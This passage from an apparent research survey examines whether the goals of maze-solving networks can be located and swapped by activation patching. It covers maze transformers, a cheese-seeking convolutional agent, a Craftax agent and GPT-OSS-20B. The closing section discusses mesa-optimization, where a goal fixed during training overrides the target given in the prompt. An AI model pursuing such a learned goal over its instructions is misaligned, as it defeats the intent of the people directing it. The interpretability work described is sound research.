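| Marker after the target | after one or more layers | near −3 | the turn depends on a copy of the target at the marker |
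| Origin on the path | in the middle layers | near −3 | information that determines the turn has arrived there |
| Origin on the path | after the last layer | always −3 | nothing, as this replaces the output |
| All four together | any layer | always −3 | nothing, as the rest of the step is then identical to run B |

Swaps at single positions in between are the informative ones. If swaps stop working at the target token after the first layer and start working at the path position, the information has moved from the token to that position. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this pattern in their tree model.

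A successful swap at the path position is still ambiguous, because the vector might contain the target or just the chosen exit. It can help to take the vector from another maze, where the route from (1,1) to (2,1) begins with (0,1), and swap it into the run on prompt A, leaving the prompt unchanged. If the path now turns to (1,2), the vector must have supplied a target, which the network combined with the maze in the prompt, since a stored turn would have sent the path to (0,1). If the path still goes to (0,1), the result is inconclusive, because the swap may have had no effect or may have brought the other maze's layout with it.

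### From one turn to a whole path

The path counts as redirected only if it goes from (1,1) to (1,2), turns down to (2,2) instead of up to (0,2), and stops at (2,1), even though the corridor continues to (2,0). It must also stay on open connections, because the models that Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested often reached their targets through walls.

A single swap can fail because copies of the old target remain. Each cell the model adds to the path creates a new position, and the heads there can still read target A from the layers below the swap. The path might therefore turn toward B once and then turn back toward A. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* found through interventions that transformers trained for goal-directed navigation on a grid rely on the direction tokens in their input across all layers. A maze model that relied on its prompt in the same way would keep picking up the old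 target.

One remedy is to repeat the swap at every new path position, using activations from run B when it has been given the same path so far. But swapping every activation in every layer would amount to running prompt B, so the experimenter should leave the target token's embedding unchanged and look for the smallest set of positions and layers where swapping redirects the path.

The baseline for the success rate should be how often the unmodified model solves prompt B. For a model that solves 80% of such prompts, redirecting 70% of paths would be close to the best possible result. If the first turn changed in 90% of mazes but only 10% of paths reached B, the swap would be changing the first turn without giving the network a usable target.

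Forced moves provide a control for damage from the swap. From (1,0), the routes to (2,1) and (0,2) share their first four steps, so swapping one target for the other shouldn't change those steps. Another control swaps in a target on the same side of the fork. Swapping (0,0) into run A should leave the first turn unchanged but end the path one step earlier.

The experiment should also include control swaps, such as activations from a prompt with the same maze and target but a reshuffled connection list, or from heads that showed no response to the target. If these redirect the path as often as the real swap does, the effect isn't specific to the target. Brinkmann and colleagues' causal scrubbing of the tree model tested swaps that should preserve the output, but a retargeting test also needs swaps that should change it in a predicted way.

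### A convolutional agent that researchers could partly redirect

The best-known attempt at retargeting used a convolutional network rather than a transformer. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that takes an image of the maze as input and chooses one move at a time. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right 5×5 region during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

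About halfway through this network there are 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers saw by eye that 11 of these channels tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in those 11 with activations from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, this move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% isn't a success rate for retargeting, because the best move may be the same for both cheese locations.

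A broader measure gave weaker results. Averaged over all open squares in 30 mazes, replacing the cheese channels' activations changed the probabilities of the moves by 1.26% when the other maze had its cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese channels therefore depend on the cheese's location, but most of the change on this measure also occurs when the location stays the same. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they would expect from their hypothesis.

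They then tried to choose the destination themselves, by setting one activation in one channel to +5.5 at the place where they wanted the agent to go. The agent often went there, though not to every part of the maze. To measure this, they took the shortest path of $t$ steps to the chosen square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of its moves:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

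where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 for the edit to one channel and 0.695 for a weaker edit to all 11.

These figures are closer to a probability per step than to a success rate. If a square is ten steps away and has a score of 0.647, the agent has about a 1.3% chance of taking the direct route without a wrong move. With a score of 0.695, the chance is about 2.6%. The agent may still arrive after a detour, which this measure doesn't count.

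The edits raised the probability of reaching squares at all distances from the route to the top right corner, but the probability was lower for squares further from that route. Swapping in channels from a maze with cheese at the bottom right mostly sent the agent to the top right instead. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways other than through the 11 channels.

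Another experiment subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, which made the agent less likely to go to the cheese. Adding this difference had no effect. For a similar vector for the top right corner, only adding worked. In Stan and Terry, adding a connection worked better than removing one. There seems to be no general rule for which direction of edit will work, so experimenters should try both.

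Retargeting a maze transformer is harder than retargeting the convolutional network in at least two ways. First, the convolutional channels are laid out like the maze, so the experimenter can see where to put the new target, while a transformer's vectors have no such layout. Second, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the maze when they measured how well the edits worked, but in the transformer test the old target stays in the prompt and competes with the new one.

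### A transformer agent that resisted the same approach

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to change the goal of a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. It follows John Wentworth's 2022 proposal to "retarget the search", which means finding and replacing the part of a network that specifies what it searches for. Linear probes predicted several plausible goals of the agent with high accuracy, but probes on the raw game observations did equally well. Steering the agent with the probe directions didn't make it pursue other goals.

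Changing the weights worked better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the agent to match the fine-tuned copies. But each transplant came from training on one particular goal, so this method doesn't let researchers give the agent an arbitrary new goal. The researchers conclude that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" and no long-term reasoning that can be redirected to a new goal.

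The failed steering of the Craftax agent is limited evidence about maze transformers. The agent isn't told which goal to pursue next, so it may never need to store one. A maze transformer gets a new target with every prompt and has to use it to produce the path.

### Decoding and patching the goal in GPT-OSS-20B

The largest model in these experiments is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it navigated grids written as text with one token per cell. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from open rooms to mazes without loops. The model could see the whole grid and reasoned briefly before each move. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. In the loop-free mazes, it did so 66.6% of the time.

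The researchers trained probes on activations from just before and just after the reasoning. Each probe took the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and classified that cell as agent, goal, wall or open space. On activations from before the reasoning, a probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% at best. It identified 83–99% of goal cells and 72–100% of agent cells, depending on grid size, but it also gave these labels to many nearby cells. Arghal and colleagues' poster shows that at most about 30% of the agent and goal labels were correct.

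They took the cell with the highest probability as the single location. On average, that cell was less than two cells from the true position, even in 15×15 grids. This is a rough location, and neighbouring cells in a maze can be many steps apart.

A linear probe reached only 39.1%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the probe's design alone could explain the low score. A linear probe adds one score from the activations to another from the coordinates, so its scores for the goal rank the cells in the same order in every grid. It couldn't locate a goal whose position varies between grids, even if the activations encoded that position linearly. The separate linear probes that read jirpy's walls don't have this problem.

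Further probes were trained to decode the next ten moves at once. The best one predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, the accuracy for getting all of the first five moves right was 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But a probe could beat guessing just by learning that routes often continue in a straight line.

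The researchers also found that, on average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the decoded grid, including 57.9% of those that were mistakes in the true grid. They conclude that many of the model's mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map. Some may, but in most conditions the moves fit the true grid better than the decoded one. Many moves that looked like errors on the decoded grid were correct in the true one, so part of the mismatch must come from the probe.

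Arghal and colleagues did intervene on the model, in experiments they call preliminary. They used pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent and shared no optimal move, and kept only pairs that the model handled correctly. They patched activations from each grid into the model's run on the other, at one of four places: the whole grid, only the changed cells, just before the reasoning, or just after it. Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the chosen move in 456 runs. If they tested every pair with all 24 combinations of place, layer and direction, those runs covered only 19 pairs.

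Patching all layers at once did change the move, but according to the main text, this worked only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. Neither result is surprising, because patching the grid tokens in every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, and patching the last token in every layer includes the final layer, which determines the output directly. To check whether patching itself disrupts the model, the researchers also patched between grids that called for the same move, and the move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

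The researchers suggest that the information determining the move is spread over many layers. The single-layer results fit this, but the model may also recover the original goal from elsewhere. After a swap in one layer at the end of the reasoning, later layers can still attend to the original grid and to the text of the reasoning, which may already name the move. For GPT-OSS-20B, there is good evidence that the goal can be roughly decoded, but none yet that changing its representation redirects the model.

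### The maze team's retargeting project

Retargeting was one of the maze project's original aims, and Ivanitskiy's page for *Understanding Search in Transformers* also lists it as part of his thesis research. The 2023 plan, *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, included the hypothesis that a maze transformer might represent targets explicitly in some layers. This hypothesis built on work on retargeting agents by Alex Turner, who also supervised the study of the cheese agent. The team's 2024 proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, listed "Goal Representation and retargeting with Maze-Transformers" as a possible project.

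No paper, thesis or code from that project seems to be public. The proposal said that none of its projects were fixed, so perhaps no one ran this one, or perhaps someone did and got a null result that wasn't worth publishing. The published edits by Spies and colleagues changed only connections.

Terry would be a good place to start. It has six layers, so the four positions at a fork require only 28 swaps, and it stores each connection as a single feature. Once a target swap worked, the experimenter could also open a wall that shortens the route to the new target. If the path went through the new opening only when both edits were present, this would be strong evidence that the network combines its target with its representation of the maze.

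### Whether a target from the prompt is a learned goal

The prompt supplies the target, and the network writes a path that ends there. Some would describe this as pursuing a goal and others as completing a sequence. They could still disagree even if swapping the target inside the network redirected the path every time.

One view is that the goal is the learned disposition to reach whatever cell the prompt names. A courier gets a different address every day but always has the goal of delivering to it. Likewise, the trained weights make the path end at the named cell, since an untrained network given the same prompt wouldn't go there. On this view, the target representation is the changeable part of the goal, and a successful swap shows that the rest of the network works with any value put into it.

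The other view is that the network has only learned what usually follows a prompt of this kind. Training rewarded it only for predicting the next token of paths that an algorithm had produced, not for reaching the cell named in the prompt. If those paths had led away from that cell, the same training would have produced a network that avoids it. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* similarly describes decision transformers, which output moves after being given an amount of reward to obtain, as models that "simulate goal-directedness".

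The point about training isn't decisive, because a network trained by reinforcement learning would also have a different goal if its reward had been different. The swap isn't decisive either, because a conditional predictor has to store its condition somewhere, and replacing that condition should redirect the sequence.

After a forced wrong turn, a network disposed to reach the target should turn around, while one that only continues familiar sequences needn't. But a failure to turn around wouldn't prove that the network lacks a goal, because it may never have learned how to turn around.

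The dispute matters less for the worry about mesa-optimization, which is that training can fix a goal in the weights that can override the goal in the prompt. The cheese agent's attraction to the top right corner is a clear example, because no edit to the cheese's location removes it.

GPT-OSS-20B may show a milder version. In grids with a useless key and no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from games in its training data. But the prompt they list for these experiments also explains at length how to use keys and emphasizes that the agent must have one to open a door, so the pull toward the key may come from the prompt. Repeating the test without that passage would help show whether it does.

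The 2024 proposal notes that mazes allow both explicit and implied goals, which suggests a cleaner comparison. It doesn't define the terms, but presumably an explicit goal is named in the prompt and an implied one has to be learned from the training paths. An experimenter could train one maze transformer on targets from all over the grid and another only on targets in the top right corner, naming the target in every prompt, and then give both networks prompts with targets outside that corner. If the second network still went to the corner, and swapping its internal representation of the named target had no effect, then on either view the corner would be a goal it learned in training.
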